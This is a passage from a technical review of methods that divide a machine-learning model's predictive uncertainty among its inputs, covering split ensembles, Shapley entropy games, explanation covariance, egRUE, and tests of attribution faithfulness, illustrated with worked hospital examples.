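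If the networks predict 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 days, the disagreement is 2. Two clusters with average variances of 4 and 7 would then have final figures of 6 and 9. Suppose an unfamiliar value in the first cluster changes the predictions to 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18. The disagreement becomes 32, and the figures rise to 36 and 39 if the sub-networks' variances stay the same. Both figures rise by 30, although nothing in the second cluster has changed. The method therefore can't attribute epistemic uncertainty, as measured by disagreement, to a cluster.

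Sarawgi and colleagues keep only the diagonal of the combined covariance matrix because they assume the sub-networks' outputs are uncorrelated. But the disagreement comes from one shared prediction, so it is perfectly correlated across the clusters.

This makes the result of the noise-injection test surprising. Sarawgi and colleagues randomly chose one input from a set with a standard deviation of 1 and added noise with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. They calculated each cluster's entropy from its variance, and only the entropy of the cluster containing that input rose. The single entropy of a deep ensemble also rose, but it could not show which input was responsible. They conclude that their method can help locate shifted inputs.

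Since only the disturbed cluster's entropy rose, its own sub-networks must have output larger variances. The disagreement must also have stayed small compared with the variances, or every cluster's entropy would have risen. The paper doesn't report disagreement and variances separately, so it is unclear why inputs so far outside the training data caused so little disagreement.

Training doesn't force a variance output to rise on unfamiliar inputs, because the loss depends only on training cases, and almost none of those lie six standard deviations from the average. The sub-networks use ReLU hidden units, whose output eventually follows a straight line far from the data, so the variance tends to continue whatever trend it had at the edge of the training range. If the model's errors were larger at high crime rates, an impossibly high crime rate would probably get a large variance. If the errors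 were smaller there, the same faulty value could make the prediction look more certain. Nearly all of the added noise was positive, so the test mostly examined the upper edge of the range. Repeating it with a mean of −6 would show whether the result also holds at the lower edge.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trustworthy Multimodal Regression with Mixture of Normal-inverse Gamma Distributions*, provide evidence that variance outputs can miss disturbed inputs. They added noise to half of the test cases and measured how often a noisy case received a higher uncertainty than a clean one, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. For a network with a single Gaussian output, the result was 50–52% on data about superconducting materials and 50–62% on CT scan data. The noise had a mean of zero and was probably much milder than in the earlier test, so the two results are compatible. Together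 they suggest that an extreme value may raise the variance even when a moderately corrupted one does not.

### Later methods

*Robustness to Missing Features using Hierarchical Clustering with Split Neural Networks* (Khincha, Sarawgi and colleagues, 2020) uses the same clusters and sub-networks for incomplete data, but does not output uncertainty. Each missing value is replaced with the average for that input. On records with missing values from a life expectancy dataset, splitting the network lowered the RMSE from 5.12 to 4.25 with eight clusters and 4.01 with two.

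If the model also had variance outputs, filling gaps with averages would make them misleading. A patient without an albumin result would get the average value. Unless another input recorded that the value was missing, the sub-network would then give the variance for a patient whose albumin was measured and normal, and the surgeon could not tell from it that the test was missing.

Sarawgi, Khincha and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty-Aware Boosted Ensembling in Multi-Modal Settings*, gave each modality its own model, with its own prediction and uncertainty, instead of a shared prediction. The models train in sequence, and each one gives more weight to the cases the previous one was uncertain about. One version also gives less weight to uncertain modalities in the final prediction. When predicting scores on a dementia test, this version had an RMSE of 4.96, compared with 5.17 for models that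 weighted cases by their errors, but the difference is within the variation between runs.

The uncertainty figures depended heavily on the training. With weighting by error, the prediction intervals averaged 4.5 points wide for speech disfluency (such as pauses), 7.3 for the interviewer's interventions and 4.5 for acoustic measurements. With weighting by uncertainty, the widths were 6.3, 5.5 and 5.3. Disfluency went from being tied for the narrowest intervals to having the widest, although the data were the same. The weighting can't explain this change, because the disfluency model trains first, before any weighting. An auditor would have identified the interviewer's interventions as the most uncertain modality in the first system and disfluency in the second.

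The method of Ma and colleagues also makes a separate prediction from each modality, and adds a branch that receives all the modalities together. Each branch outputs a prediction δ, a weight γ for how much evidence supports it, and two numbers, α and β, which give a noise estimate of β/(α − 1). The combined prediction is the average of the branches' predictions, weighted by γ. If one branch predicts 8 with a weight of 1 and another predicts 12 with a weight of 3, the combined prediction is 11.

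In this method, unlike in the deep split ensemble, a conflict between modalities can raise the overall uncertainty. If α and β are both 2 in each of these two branches, each branch has a noise estimate of 2. The combined estimate is 2.86 with the conflicting predictions, but would be 1.14 if the branches agreed.

Ma and colleagues tested 500 cases with noise in one modality and 500 with noise in the other, and the uncertainty estimates for each modality showed which one was noisy. The overall uncertainty also did better than the plain Gaussian model's. On the superconductor data, its noise estimate ranked noisy cases above clean ones 59–89% of the time. Its epistemic estimate did so only 54–58% of the time, although the noisy inputs were the unfamiliar ones.

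These figures mean something different from those of the deep split ensemble, because each depends on how well a modality predicts the outcome on its own. In the CT data, where the task was to locate an image along the body, the RMSE was 1.67 from bone measurements alone, 4.49 from air pockets alone and 0.91 for the combined model. A high figure for air pockets might mean only that they predict location poorly, even in a perfect scan. Separate predictions also don't solve the same-sign example, because the outcome's variance given either input alone is still 5. Only a branch that receives both inputs could give 9 or 1.

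Recent work still estimates a variance for each modality, but for the network's internal features instead of its predictions. *URMF* (2026), a system for detecting sarcasm in text and images, represents each modality as a Gaussian distribution over internal features and samples from it. *Embracing Aleatoric Uncertainty in Medical Multimodal Learning with Missing Modalities* (2026) does something similar with patient data. Because these variances describe the spread of an internal representation rather than of an outcome such as a test score or a length of stay, comparing them with the model's errors would not show whether they are the right size.

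## Dividing a model's total uncertainty among its inputs

The deep split ensemble gives each cluster an uncertainty figure, but the figures overlap and don't add up to a total. Other methods divide a single measure of a prediction's uncertainty among the inputs. Many of them use Shapley values.

### Shapley values

Suppose a model predicts the length of a hospital stay from two test results. The variance is 10 with neither result, 6 with the first alone, 8 with the second alone and 1 with both. If the first result arrives before the second, it lowers the variance by 4, from 10 to 6. If it arrives after the second, it lowers the variance by 7, from 8 to 1. Its Shapley value is the average of these changes, −5.5. The second result lowers the variance by 2 if it arrives before the first and by 5 if it arrives after, so its Shapley value is −3.5. The two Shapley values add up to −9, the total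 change in variance from 10 to 1.

With d inputs, the share of input j is:

φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S of the inputs other than j, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The function v(S) gives the uncertainty when the model has only the inputs in S. Game theorists call v a game and the inputs its players. The factor in front is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before j.

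This is the only rule that has all four of these properties. The shares add up to the total change. Two inputs with the same effect get equal shares. An input that never changes v gets zero. If v is the sum of two games, each input's share is the sum of its shares in those games. The last property is useful for an ensemble, whose total entropy is the sum of an aleatoric part and an epistemic part. Developers can divide each part separately, and an input's two shares will add up to its share of the total.

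The rule leaves open what v measures, and that choice determines which of the four meanings a share has. In the example above, v compares predictions with and without a test result, so the shares measure information. For propagated error, v(S) could be the variance that arises when only the inputs in S have measurement errors. In the earlier hospital example, errors in A and B contributed 9 and 4, and a correlation between the errors added 6. Shapley values split the 6 equally, so A gets 12 and B gets 7.

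### Two entropy games

Watson and colleagues turn the two calculations described earlier into games. In the leave-out game, v(S) is the entropy of the outcome given only the inputs in S, and the shares add up to the entropy with all of this patient's inputs minus the entropy with none. In the averaging game, v(S) is the full model's entropy averaged over the possible values of the inputs outside S, and the shares add up to this patient's entropy minus the average entropy across patients.

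The averaging game can fail to reflect a test's value, as with the two blood tests in the hospital example. If a test always identifies a disease that half of all patients have, its share is −1 bit in the leave-out game. In the averaging game its share is zero, because the full model always has the test result, so the entropy of its prediction is zero for every patient.

Watson and colleagues prove that, for any subset S, the entropy is higher in the leave-out game by a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, this divergence equals the average information that the absent inputs would provide about the outcome, so the two games agree on a subset only when the absent inputs would provide none.

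The leave-out game also distinguishes between informative results and reassuring ones, which reduce uncertainty. For the first surgical patient, a low albumin result gets a share of +0.21 bits because it raises the entropy. Watson and colleagues also analyse an earlier game that measures how far the inputs move the predicted distribution. In that game, albumin's share would be 0.09 bits, and the total can never be negative. Both figures are correct, because the result was informative and also made the outcome harder to predict.

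Watson and colleagues use the averaging game in all their experiments. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty* gives a practical reason for this choice. The leave-out game requires a predictive distribution for every subset of inputs, and 20 inputs have more than a million subsets. A trained model normally provides a distribution only for the full set.

Averaged aleatoric entropy measures noise level, and averaged epistemic entropy measures unfamiliarity, in both cases relative to the average patient.

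In one experiment, Watson and colleagues simulated an outcome from ten inputs, five of which affected only its mean and five only its variance. They trained one model on 2,000 cases to predict the outcome and another to predict the logarithm of the first model's squared errors. For the second model, the shares of the five inputs that affected only the mean clustered around zero, as they should. The case was favourable because no input affected both the mean and the variance.

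### Filling in the absent inputs

The averaging game also depends on which values replace the absent inputs. The previous section described patients whose noise variance is 1, plus 8 if they have a chronic condition and plus 4 if they live alone. Suppose half of the patients have the condition, and the same half live alone. Their variance is 13, and the average over all patients is 7.

One approach draws the absent values from similar patients. Anyone with the condition lives alone, so either fact by itself gives a variance of 13, and each input gets a share of 3. The other approach draws each absent value independently. The condition alone gives an average variance of 11 and living alone gives 9, so their shares are 4 and 2. Both pairs of shares add up to 6, the difference between 13 and 7.

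The split of 4 and 2 looks more accurate because it matches the separate effects of the two inputs. But the training data contain no patients with only one of the two, so a real model would have to extrapolate the variance for such patients, and drawing the inputs independently could then give almost any split. Drawing them from similar patients avoids this problem but requires a model of how the inputs depend on one another.

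Watson and colleagues used a simulation with four inputs, where they could calculate the correct shares, to compare several ways of filling in absent inputs. When the inputs were correlated, methods that took the correlations into account tended to do better, but no method was best in every case. An uncertainty report that uses Shapley values should therefore state how the software fills in absent inputs.

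### Clusters as players

A player can also be a whole feature cluster. The software then adds or removes all the inputs in a cluster together, and the clusters' shares sum to the total change. With three clusters, it needs only eight values of v, however many inputs each contains.

This handles noise that depends on two clusters together. In the earlier example, the noise variance was 9 when two test results had the same sign and 1 when they had opposite signs. Averaging over either result or both gives 5. When the signs match, v is therefore 5 with neither result or only one, and 9 with both. Each result contributes 0 if it comes first and 4 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 2. Adding the two shares to the average variance of 5 gives the correct variance of 9. This requires the variance to come from a model that receives both results together.

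The shares depend on how the developers form the clusters. Suppose that knowing three inputs lowers the variance by 6, but knowing only one or two of them doesn't lower it at all. Each input's share is then −2. If the first two inputs form a cluster, the cluster and the third input count as two players. Neither lowers the variance without the other, so each gets −3. The first two inputs now have a combined share of −3 instead of −4. Auditors comparing two systems should check that both use the same clusters.

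### Interval widths

Some models output an interval instead of a variance or an entropy. Conformal prediction is a common way to build one from the model's errors on calibration cases kept out of the training data. With 99 calibration patients, the 90th smallest error sets the half-width of a 90% interval. If that error is 4 days, a prediction of 10 days gets an interval from 6 to 14. Such intervals contain the true value at least 90% of the time on average if new patients resemble the calibration patients.

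*Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) attributes conformal intervals to features. A natural game sets v(S) to the width of the interval from a model trained and calibrated with only the inputs in S. If leaving out albumin raised the 90th smallest error from 4 days to 6, the width would rise from 8 days to 12. The shares in this game measure how much information each input provides. Mehdiyev and colleagues instead used intervals from a type of random forest and, according to Iversen and colleagues, estimated Shapley values directly for those intervals.

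In its simplest form, conformal prediction gives every patient an interval of the same width, so the shares describe the model as a whole. Calculating shares for a single patient requires intervals whose width varies with the inputs. The width also combines noise, gaps in the training data and the model's avoidable errors, and dividing it among the inputs doesn't separate these three sources. The 90% guarantee applies to the interval and doesn't make the shares any more reliable.

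### Forecasts with several outcomes

A hospital might forecast its demand for beds on Monday and Tuesday together. *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games* extends the averaging game to such forecasts in three ways. The marginal game divides the entropy of each day's forecast separately. The sequential game divides the entropy that remains for each day once demand on the earlier days is known. The joint game divides the entropy of the whole forecast, and an input's joint share is the sum of its sequential shares. The input's effect on the dependence between days is the sum of its marginal shares minus its joint share.

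An input can affect that dependence without changing the uncertainty of any single day. In a synthetic test with four inputs and four outcomes, one input controlled only the correlation between outcomes. For a case with a correlation of about 0.92, that input received a share of exactly zero in the marginal game but the largest negative share in the sequential game.

An input with a negative share in the joint game can still increase risk. Suppose each day's demand has a normal distribution with a variance of 1. Raising the correlation between the days from 0 to 0.92 lowers the joint entropy by 0.94 nats, because knowing Monday's demand now makes Tuesday's easier to predict. But it also raises the variance of the two-day total from 2 to 3.84. A hospital that draws on one budget for both days therefore faces more risk, even though the input that raised the correlation appears to reduce uncertainty.

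The paper also compares two electricity forecasting models, DeepAR and Chronos, whose average errors were nearly equal (0.127 and 0.130). Dependence between outcomes accounted for a much larger proportion of the attributions for Chronos than for DeepAR. However, the two methods of estimating entropy from samples gave substantially different results for Chronos, so that proportion is uncertain.

### Covariance of explanations

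Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, start from the disagreement between the members of an ensemble. Their method, which gave all the disagreement to the drug dose in the earlier hospital example, measures how the members' feature attributions vary together. If rₘᵢ is the attribution to input i in member m, r̄ᵢ is its average and M is the number of members, the entry for inputs i and j is:

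Rᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σₘ (rₘᵢ − r̄ᵢ)(rₘⱼ − r̄ⱼ)

The result is a table with one row and one column for each input. The diagonal holds the variance of each input's attribution across members, and the other entries hold the covariances between inputs' attributions. If each member's attributions add up to its prediction, all the entries add up to the variance of the predictions. Ordinary Shapley values add up only to the difference between a member's prediction and its average prediction, so a table based on them omits any differences between members' averages.

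A full table is hard to read when there are many inputs, so Bley and colleagues suggest two summaries. One keeps only the diagonal. The other divides each covariance equally between its two inputs, which amounts to adding up each row.

The diagonal can be badly misleading. Suppose each of an ensemble's three members multiplies two inputs by weights and adds the results. The weights are 0 and 2 in the first member, 1 and 1 in the second, and 2 and 0 in the third. Training can easily produce these weights when the two inputs are nearly identical in the training data, because all three combinations then fit equally well.

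For a patient with a value of 2 on both inputs, all three members predict 4. Their attributions are 0, 2 and 4 for the first input and 4, 2 and 0 for the second. Each set has a variance of 8/3, so the diagonal assigns 8/3 to each input even though the members agree on the prediction. In the full table, the two covariances of −8/3 cancel these variances.

For a patient with values of 2 and −2, the members predict −4, 0 and 4, with a variance of 32/3. The diagonal is still 8/3 for each input, even though the members agree about the first patient and disagree strongly about this one. The row sums are correct for both patients, with each input getting 0 for the first and 16/3 for the second.

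Putting the two inputs in one cluster also solves the problem, because the software adds up the cluster's attributions for each member before calculating the variance. The cluster's variance is then 0 for the first patient and 32/3 for the second. Clusters based on correlation suit this method because the weights of correlated inputs tend to cancel.

Bley and colleagues nevertheless found that the diagonal did slightly better than the row sums when they removed the highest-ranked inputs and measured how quickly the variance fell. They suggest that the covariances become unreliable as a case moves further from the original. The diagonal may therefore be useful for ranking inputs, even though its figures are not parts of the total.

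The covariances can also show which features contribute to the uncertainty jointly, which the diagonal can't. Bley and colleagues trained ten networks on German electricity prices from 2019 and examined three stormy days in February 2020. Around midnight, the combination of high renewable production and low demand contributed strongly to the networks' disagreement. This led the researchers to residual demand, which is demand minus renewable production. Over the whole month, the networks disagreed more when residual demand was low. Bley and colleagues treat the disagreement as a measure of price volatility. The networks could also have disagreed because the 2019 data contained few days with so much wind, and the covariances can't distinguish the two explanations.

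Some attribution methods, including the one used in the electricity study, always assign zero attribution to an input whose value is zero. Developers often rescale inputs so that their average is zero, in which case an average value could never appear as a source of disagreement. Bley and colleagues avoided this by replacing each electricity input with four shifted copies, so that at least one copy was always nonzero.

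### Attributing a variance output

Iversen and colleagues use Shapley values to attribute a network's variance output, which amounts to playing the averaging game with variance in place of entropy. The two measures have different scales. For a normal distribution, entropy depends on the logarithm of the variance, so raising the variance from 1 to 4 adds as much entropy as raising it from 4 to 16.

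Training the mean and variance together can be unstable. Iversen and colleagues first train the network on squared error alone and then switch to a loss that includes the variance. Developers can also add a variance output to an existing network by giving its last layer a second set of weights and continuing to train it.

Iversen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 75 inputs, of which 70 affected only the mean and five affected only the noise. The version with Shapley values ranked the five noise inputs highest when its attributions were averaged over many cases, but it was less reliable for individual cases. In a typical case, it recovered 85% of the noise inputs when the noise followed a simple formula and 70% when it followed a more complex one. With the complex formula, only 44% of the total attribution went to the five noise inputs, and the rest went to inputs that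 did not affect the noise. The method is therefore better suited to auditing a whole model than to explaining one patient's uncertainty.

Two faster attribution methods, applied to the same variance output, recovered 75% of the noise inputs with the simple formula but only about 40% with the complex one. Watson and colleagues' approach recovered 59% and 49%, respectively, though the comparison isn't quite fair because Iversen and colleagues applied that approach to boosted decision trees instead of the same neural network. CLUE searches for a similar case with lower uncertainty and scores each input by how much it has to change. It recovered 7%, the same as would be expected from picking five of the 75 inputs at random.

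Iversen and colleagues also added five artificial noise inputs to real data on wine, aircraft control and law students. The Shapley version recovered 85–93% of them. For the complex formula, they first copied each training case 50 times and gave every copy different noise. This makes the noise much easier to learn than it would be from hospital data, where no patient appears 50 times with different outcomes.

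In one test, each image contained a white digit that set the mean of the outcome and a grey digit that set its standard deviation. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces an output back through the network, attributed the variance mostly to the grey digit. Integrated Gradients, which adds up the output's slopes along a path from a reference image to the actual one, attributed similar amounts to both digits. An auditor using Integrated Gradients might have concluded that the white digit was a source of noise.

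The method works only for aleatoric uncertainty, and its accuracy depends on the network's variance output. If the network assigns a low variance to an unfamiliar patient, even a perfect attribution of that variance would not show that the patient's unfamiliarity is a reason for caution.

### Reconstruction error

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* introduces the Expected Gradients Reconstruction Uncertainty Estimate (egRUE), whose total measures how poorly a case's inputs are reconstructed rather than the spread of the outcome. The method divides the prediction network into an encoder, which condenses the inputs into a smaller set of features, and a head, which makes the prediction from those features. It then trains a decoder to reconstruct the original inputs from the same features. Poor reconstruction suggests that a case differs from the training data.

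egRUE gives more weight to errors in inputs that matter to the prediction. If xⱼ is an input, x̂ⱼ its reconstruction and φⱼ its attribution for the prediction, then:

uncertainty = Σⱼ ωⱼ |xⱼ − x̂ⱼ|, where ωⱼ = |φⱼ| / Σₖ |φₖ|

Each term is one input's contribution. Suppose the reconstruction errors for age, smoking and diet are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9, and their weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each error by its weight gives contributions of 0.04, 0.40 and 0.09, for a total of 0.53. Diet has the largest reconstruction error but contributes little because it barely affects the prediction. Weighting the errors raised the correlation between uncertainty and prediction error from 0.59 to 0.69 on lung cancer data and from 0.54 to 0.60 on colorectal cancer data.

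Of the four meanings, unfamiliarity is closest to what egRUE's contributions measure. They don't measure noise. For example, the second surgical patient has a complete and perhaps ordinary record, but one in five such patients died. A decoder could still reconstruct that record perfectly, which would make egRUE's uncertainty estimate zero.

This matters for interpreting the paper's main example, a man whom the model wrongly classified as having lung cancer. The prediction's uncertainty was 0.916, of which 0.48 came from the input "smoker: yes". An oncologist commented that a yes/no answer is insufficient and that doctors need to know how much he smokes. The comment is medically sensible, but the 0.48 is little evidence for it. The figure shows that the decoder reconstructed the answer poorly and that smoking mattered to the prediction, but not that a cigarette count would make the prediction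 more certain.

The paper compares egRUE with other uncertainty measures on four medical datasets. egRUE correlated most strongly with prediction error on three of them: lung cancer (0.69), retinal scans (0.44) and blood cell images (0.55). On the colorectal cancer data, the entropy of the model's prediction correlated more strongly than egRUE (0.70 versus 0.60). Entropy came close on the lung cancer data, at 0.68, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs. egRUE therefore had no clear advantage on the two patient-record datasets over entropy, which doesn't require a decoder.

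The image results favour egRUE more clearly, but the test sets mixed images like those in training with images from other sources, and a measure of unfamiliarity should do well on such a mixture. The paper also claims improvements of up to 330% over deep ensembles in correlation with error. That figure matches the colorectal data, where the ensemble's correlation was −0.26, so it reflects the ensemble's poor performance more than egRUE's own performance.

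A theorem in the paper states that the prediction error always lies between two positive multiples of the uncertainty. The proof assumes that the layers can be inverted and that the activations are linear, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula. Neither assumption is realistic for image networks or for an encoder that condenses its inputs.

The theorem also can't hold when outcomes are noisy. Suppose two patients have identical inputs and a predicted stay of 10 days, but one stays 10 days and the other 14. Their uncertainty is the same, and the lower limit requires it to be zero because the first patient's error is zero. The upper limit then requires the second patient's error to be zero too, but it is 4 days. The upper limit for egRUE also involves dividing by the smallest weight, so it becomes infinite if any input has no effect on the prediction. The theorem therefore doesn't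 justify treating egRUE as a guaranteed limit on a patient's prediction error.

### Cost and access

Exact Shapley values quickly become impractical to compute as the number of inputs grows. Watson and colleagues count more than 500 billion subsets for a model with 40 inputs. The formula gives the most weight to very small and very large subsets, so just over 0.1% of the subsets carry half of the total weight. That is still more than 500 million subsets, so software estimates the shares from a random sample. The other methods need far fewer calculations but more access to the model.

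| Method | Meaning | Kind of uncertainty | Access to the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy game, leaving inputs out | Information | Total | A predictive distribution for each subset of inputs | Very high |
| Entropy game, averaging over absent inputs | Noise level or unfamiliarity | Total, aleatoric or epistemic | Uncertainty output only | Many runs of the model per case |
| Interval-width game with retraining | Information | Total | Training and calibration data | A new model for each subset |
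| Games for several outcomes | Noise level or unfamiliarity | Total, unless the model separates the kinds | Joint distribution or samples from it | Many runs, often with many samples each |
| Covariance of explanations | Unfamiliarity | Epistemic | Every ensemble member | One explanation per member |
| Attribution of a variance output | Noise level | Aleatoric | A network with a variance output | One explanation |
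| egRUE | Closest to unfamiliarity | Closest to epistemic | Encoder, slopes and a trained decoder | About 0.002 seconds per case |

A hospital that buys a model may see only the model's outputs, which rules out egRUE and usually the covariance method. The hospital could still use the averaging game if it could run the model on altered records and the outputs included an uncertainty figure.

Developers with full access can combine methods. If each member of an ensemble outputs a mean and a variance, they can use Iversen and colleagues' method to attribute the average variance and Bley and colleagues' method to attribute the disagreement between members. Neither attribution would include measurement errors, such as those of the quick blood tests in the hospital example, because the ensemble treats its inputs as exact. The developers would have to add the uncertainty from these errors using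 the formula for propagated error.

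## How to tell whether an attribution is right

An attribution can mislead by misrepresenting the model's uncertainty estimate, or by correctly representing an estimate that is itself wrong. Suppose a model that predicts length of hospital stay gives patients with a chronic condition a noise variance of 16 and everyone else 1, and an attribution assigns the excess of 15 to the condition. The attribution correctly describes the model's estimate. But these patients' stays may be as predictable as anyone else's, while the model's predictions for them are nearly four days off because it handles the condition badly. In that case, the variance output has learned the size of the model's errors. A hospital that follows the attribution will keep beds available for longer when it should be improving the model.

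*But Are You Sure?* (Marx, Park and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes explanations for auditing a model from explanations for learning about the world. An auditor who wants to know how a system arrives at its uncertainty figures needs only an attribution that is faithful to the model, but a surgeon deciding whether to order a test also needs the uncertainty estimate to be right.

Researchers can check both on synthetic data, where they choose the noise. Iversen and colleagues, for example, counted how many of five noise inputs each method recovered. With real patients, nobody knows the correct attribution, so researchers test for properties that a faithful attribution should have.

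### Eight tests of faithfulness

Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues (2026) assembled eight such tests in *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story*. They took four properties from research on explaining predictions: correctness, consistency, continuity and compactness. They added a fifth, conveyance, which requires an input's attribution to rise when that input becomes more uncertain.

They trained small networks on Wine Quality, which has 11 chemical measurements per wine and a quality score as the outcome, and on MNIST, which consists of images of handwritten digits. They used Monte Carlo dropout instead of a full ensemble, running one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off. They scored each input by how much its attribution varied across runs, as in the diagonal version of Bley and colleagues' covariance method.

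The table shows the wine results for three of the five attribution methods. Integrated Gradients is deterministic, while SHAP and LIME use random sampling. SHAP estimates a prediction's Shapley values from samples, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions for randomly altered copies of a case.

| Property | Test | Better | Integrated Gradients | Sampled SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
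| Correctness | Uncertainty left after replacing the top-ranked inputs (feature flipping) | Lower | 1.119 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Consistency | Same proportions with a new random seed | Higher | 0.979 | 0.964 | 0.947 |
| Consistency | Same rank order with a new random seed | Higher | 0.967 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Continuity | Relative change in attribution after a small change to the case | Lower | 25.9 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
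| Compactness | Entropy of the inputs' shares | Lower | 1.704 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Conveyance | Relative rise in rank of a disturbed input | Higher | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
| Conveyance | Same proportions as an analytical approximation | Higher | 0.916 | 0.626 | 0.682 |
| Conveyance | Same rank order as an analytical approximation | Higher | 0.899 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

With a new random seed, sampled SHAP's attributions kept almost the same proportions (0.964), but the order of the inputs was almost completely random (0.005). The attributions were nearly equal (their entropy was 2.378, and the maximum for 11 inputs is 2.398), so tiny random differences determined the order. Nearly equal attributions also change little from case to case, which probably explains SHAP's excellent continuity score. A method that always gave every input the same share would get perfect scores for continuity and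 consistent proportions without showing which inputs made a prediction uncertain.

These results are not evidence against Watson and colleagues' entropy games. The covariance method assumes that the attributions are deterministic and linear in the prediction. Random sampling breaks this assumption and adds variance to every input's attribution. In the earlier hospital example, only the drug dose caused disagreement, with a variance of 6. If sampling added a variance of 10 to each of the four inputs, their attributions would be 10, 10, 10 and 16, and running the network more times would not remove this added variance. An entropy game divides the entropy among the inputs. Sampling errors raise or lower each input's share at random, so they average out as the number of samples grows.

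Schiller and colleagues included the two sampling methods to see whether the tests would expose this problem. Most did, but feature flipping, the usual test of correctness, hardly distinguished SHAP's nearly random order (1.219) from Integrated Gradients' order (1.119). One reason they give is that replacing inputs can move a case outside the training data and create new uncertainty.

The rank test for conveyance is also hard to interpret. Schiller and colleagues raised one input at a time to four standard deviations above its average, then divided that input's improvement in rank by its old rank. Moving from sixth place to second scores 4/6 = 0.67, but moving from second to sixth scores −2. Because falls count for more than rises, a random order of 11 inputs would score −0.65 on average, not zero. The best possible average is 0.73 and the worst is −2.02. The paper doesn't give these three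 values, but they follow from its formula. Compared with these values, the paper's scores show that Integrated Gradients ranked the disturbed input first almost every time, SHAP did little better than chance, and LIME ranked it last almost every time.

On MNIST, Schiller and colleagues inverted the colours of 25 patches in each image. The average rank score was negative for every method, from −0.14 to −0.44, and they conclude that the disturbed pixels fell in rank. They leave open whether the attributions or the test are at fault. A negative average doesn't prove that most of the disturbed pixels fell, because a few that drop from near the top can outweigh many that rise. Some of the methods also always assign zero attribution to inputs with the value zero. If black pixels have that value, turning a white pixel black would remove its attribution under those methods, however uncertain the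 network became.

The other two conveyance tests compare each attribution with a formula for how dropout's randomness passes through the network. On the wine data, their scores barely correlated with the rank test's (−0.11 to 0.09). Schiller and colleagues see the tests as complementary. But agreement with the formula shows only that a method computes dropout's effect correctly, so these two tests measure something closer to correctness than to conveyance.

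Schiller and colleagues also tried dropconnect, which switches off random connections instead of units. It had better feature-flipping scores than dropout on both datasets and usually agreed more closely with the formula. However, they applied dropconnect only to the last layer and dropout to all the linear layers, so the comparison doesn't show which technique is better.

Finally, they checked the tests themselves by measuring, for each pair of attribution methods, whether both methods got their best scores from a test on the same cases. The average rank correlation was below 0.5 in 12 of the 16 combinations of test and dataset. This figure measures agreement between the scores, not between the inputs the methods identify. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a direct comparison for explanations of predictions. Across six methods and four tasks, the median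 rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was also below 0.5.

Schiller and colleagues also measured how consistently each test ranks the attribution methods from case to case. Feature flipping had a consistency of 0.85 on the wine data but 0.26 on MNIST. The rank test had a consistency of 0.03 on MNIST, so the choice of images would largely determine which method looked best. They present their experiments, which cover only two datasets, as an illustration rather than as general conclusions.

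None of the eight tests compares the uncertainty estimate with actual outcomes, so a method could pass all of them while explaining an estimate that is badly wrong.

### Correlated inputs

Suppose a hospital's records contain the same blood test twice, under two names. Together the copies contribute 6 to a prediction's variance, and a third input contributes 4. Shapley values split the 6 equally between the copies, so each gets 3 and the third input ranks first. If the developers put the copies in one cluster, the cluster gets 6 and ranks first instead. The ranking therefore depends on how the developers cluster the inputs, even when the patient and the model are the same.

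Exact duplicates are rare, but medical records often contain near-duplicates, such as two blood tests of kidney function. The more columns carry the same information, the less important each one looks, so ten copies would get 0.6 each. Clusters can also distort the ranking in the other direction, because twenty weak inputs that contribute 0.5 each would form a cluster with a total of 10, although no single input matters much.

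Retraining can change how a network's attribution is split between two copies of the same input. Either copy works equally well, so the network might rely entirely on the first, giving attributions of 6 and 0. After retraining from a different random start, they might be 0 and 6. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and complete, meaning that it ranks every pair. If two equally good models rank the copies in opposite orders, a faithful ranking has to change between them, which stability rules out, so the only solution is to declare a tie.

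They report that 68% of 77 public datasets had unstable rankings, and they propose averaging the attributions over many models. With 25 models, they report, the rate of reversals falls below 1%. But averaging gives the two blood tests 3 each, which ranks the third input first again. Only grouping the two tests into a cluster gives a stable result that also shows their full attribution of 6.

The paper is a preprint by independent researchers. They checked their proofs by computer, which confirms that the conclusions follow from the assumptions but not that the assumptions hold for a particular hospital's model. The theorem is about the average importance of inputs for predictions, but the same argument would apply to uncertainty whenever equally good models attribute it to different copies.

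Attributions can also be unstable for inputs that aren't duplicates. In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) split a cancer gene dataset three ways and got three classifiers with perfect test scores but different top genes. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, a single fitted model gave the strongest input an importance of zero. When they refitted the model to resampled data 10 times, that input ranked second, and with 1,000 refits it ranked first.

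A stable attribution may still be wrong about the world. Marx and colleagues simulated data with three inputs, where only the first affected the outcome but the second was highly correlated with the first. Linear models fitted to 100 subsamples of the data consistently underestimated the first input's importance. Marx and colleagues therefore calculate a range that contains the true importance with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Their frequentist version depends on the true process being among the models they consider, and nobody can verify that for the process behind a hospital's data.

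### The reference case

Every share is relative to a reference case or population, often called the baseline. Suppose a model's noise variance is 1, plus the square of a patient's fever in degrees above normal, plus 6 for a heart condition. A patient with the condition and a fever of 3 degrees has a variance of 1 + 9 + 6 = 16. If the baseline is a healthy person, the fever contributes 9 and the condition 6. If the baseline is a patient with a fever of 2 degrees and no heart condition, the fever contributes 9 − 4 = 5 and the condition still contributes 6. Changing the baseline changes the top-ranked input from the fever to the heart condition, although the patient, model and attribution method are the same.

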